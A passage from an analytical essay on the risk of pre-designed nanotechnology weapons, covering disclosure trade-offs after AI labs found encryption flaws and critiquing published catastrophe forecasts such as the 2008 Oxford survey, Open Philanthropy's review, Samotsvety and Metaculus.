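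Finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, which the statement rightly gives as a reason to look for attacks in advance. But the pause works only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, and according to the statement, laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

Partial disclosure also has drawbacks. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two American notices issued on 2 December. One, from the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat", but the other, which the agency issued with two other federal bodies, found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting notices unsettled financial markets. A government that announced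 an unspecified nanotechnology weapon could expect a much worse reaction, especially from its rivals.

A pause also helps more with software than it would with a physical weapon. Once the new encryption software is written, companies can copy it to any number of computers. A defence against an airborne replicator would require machines to be built and put in the right places.

### What the numerical estimates leave out

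To include all this, a forecaster would need to estimate the chance of a breakthrough, the length of the window, the number of holders and the danger each poses. Published estimates generally combine these into one number or give none.

The best-known figures come from a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), participants gave their best guesses of the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers included:

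| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5 percent | 1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Superintelligent AI | 10 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| All nuclear wars | 30 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| All wars | 98 percent | 30 percent | 4 percent |

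Participants thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely to cause extinction as a nanotechnology accident, which fits Drexler's emphasis on deliberate use. But Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and advised readers to take it "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and counting those as zero would have lowered the medians. People who attend a conference on catastrophe may also be more worried than other experts. And the median chance of extinction was higher for nanotechnology weapons than for all wars together, which would make sense only if participants expected such weapons to be used largely outside war.

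Participants were not told about design-ahead or asked whether defences would be ready in time, so there is no way to tell what the 25 percent means. If they were certain of a breakthrough and expected a five-year window, they were assuming a yearly chance of about 5.6 percent that a million people would die. If they gave the breakthrough a 50 percent chance, the yearly chance would be about 13 percent. They may also have had something else in mind.

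Open Philanthropy's review gives no probability. Its staff relied mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler and his critic Richard Jones, and called the work a shallow investigation. They concluded that the technology would probably make new weapons substantially easier to develop and produce, and they worried about new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. They considered gray goo much more uncertain, and both Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought other dangers were more likely and would come first.

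The people they spoke to thought a sudden, dangerous advance would be extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless it came from a secret Manhattan Project. The number of steps left gives this view some support. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists five milestones, from guiding a single chemical reaction to making the first large object, with three-dimensional structures, motors and assemblers in between. Nobody had yet built a motor by mechanosynthesis. An observer could follow progress through most of these stages and see the breakthrough coming, but would learn nothing from them about a library of weapon designs on a government computer. The review lists the search for defensive technologies as an open question, but it discusses weapon design mainly as something that would get easier once the factories existed.

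More recent forecasters have paid the subject much less attention. In *Samotsvety probabilities for potential precursors of existential risk* (Samotsvety, 2024), seven members of a forecasting group estimated the chance that various causes would each kill more than a million people in a single year during the next decade. They gave 23 percent for war and 10 percent for AI, with individual estimates for AI ranging from 1 to 40 percent. The list includes alien invasion and the shutdown of a simulated universe, but not nanotechnology. Nanotechnology could still fall under "the unexpected", to which they gave 21 percent. Ten years is also a short time for a technology that still needs several breakthroughs.

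In the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) on the forecasting website Metaculus, 183 forecasters gave a 2 percent chance that nanotechnology would be the cause of a global catastrophe, if one occurs, compared with 28 percent for AI. A smaller group of 83 gave a 48 percent chance that a nanotechnology catastrophe would kill at least 95 percent of people. The equivalent figure for a biological catastrophe was 8 percent. These forecasters evidently think a nanotechnology disaster is unlikely but would be exceptionally severe. The questions will not be settled until 2101.

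Neither set of forecasts gives separate estimates for worlds with and without finished weapon designs, and much of the effect of designing ahead would be counted in other categories. If an AI system designed a nanotechnology weapon and a government used it in a war, the deaths would count under both AI and war by Samotsvety's rules. A conventional war that began because one government feared another's stored designs would count only as war.
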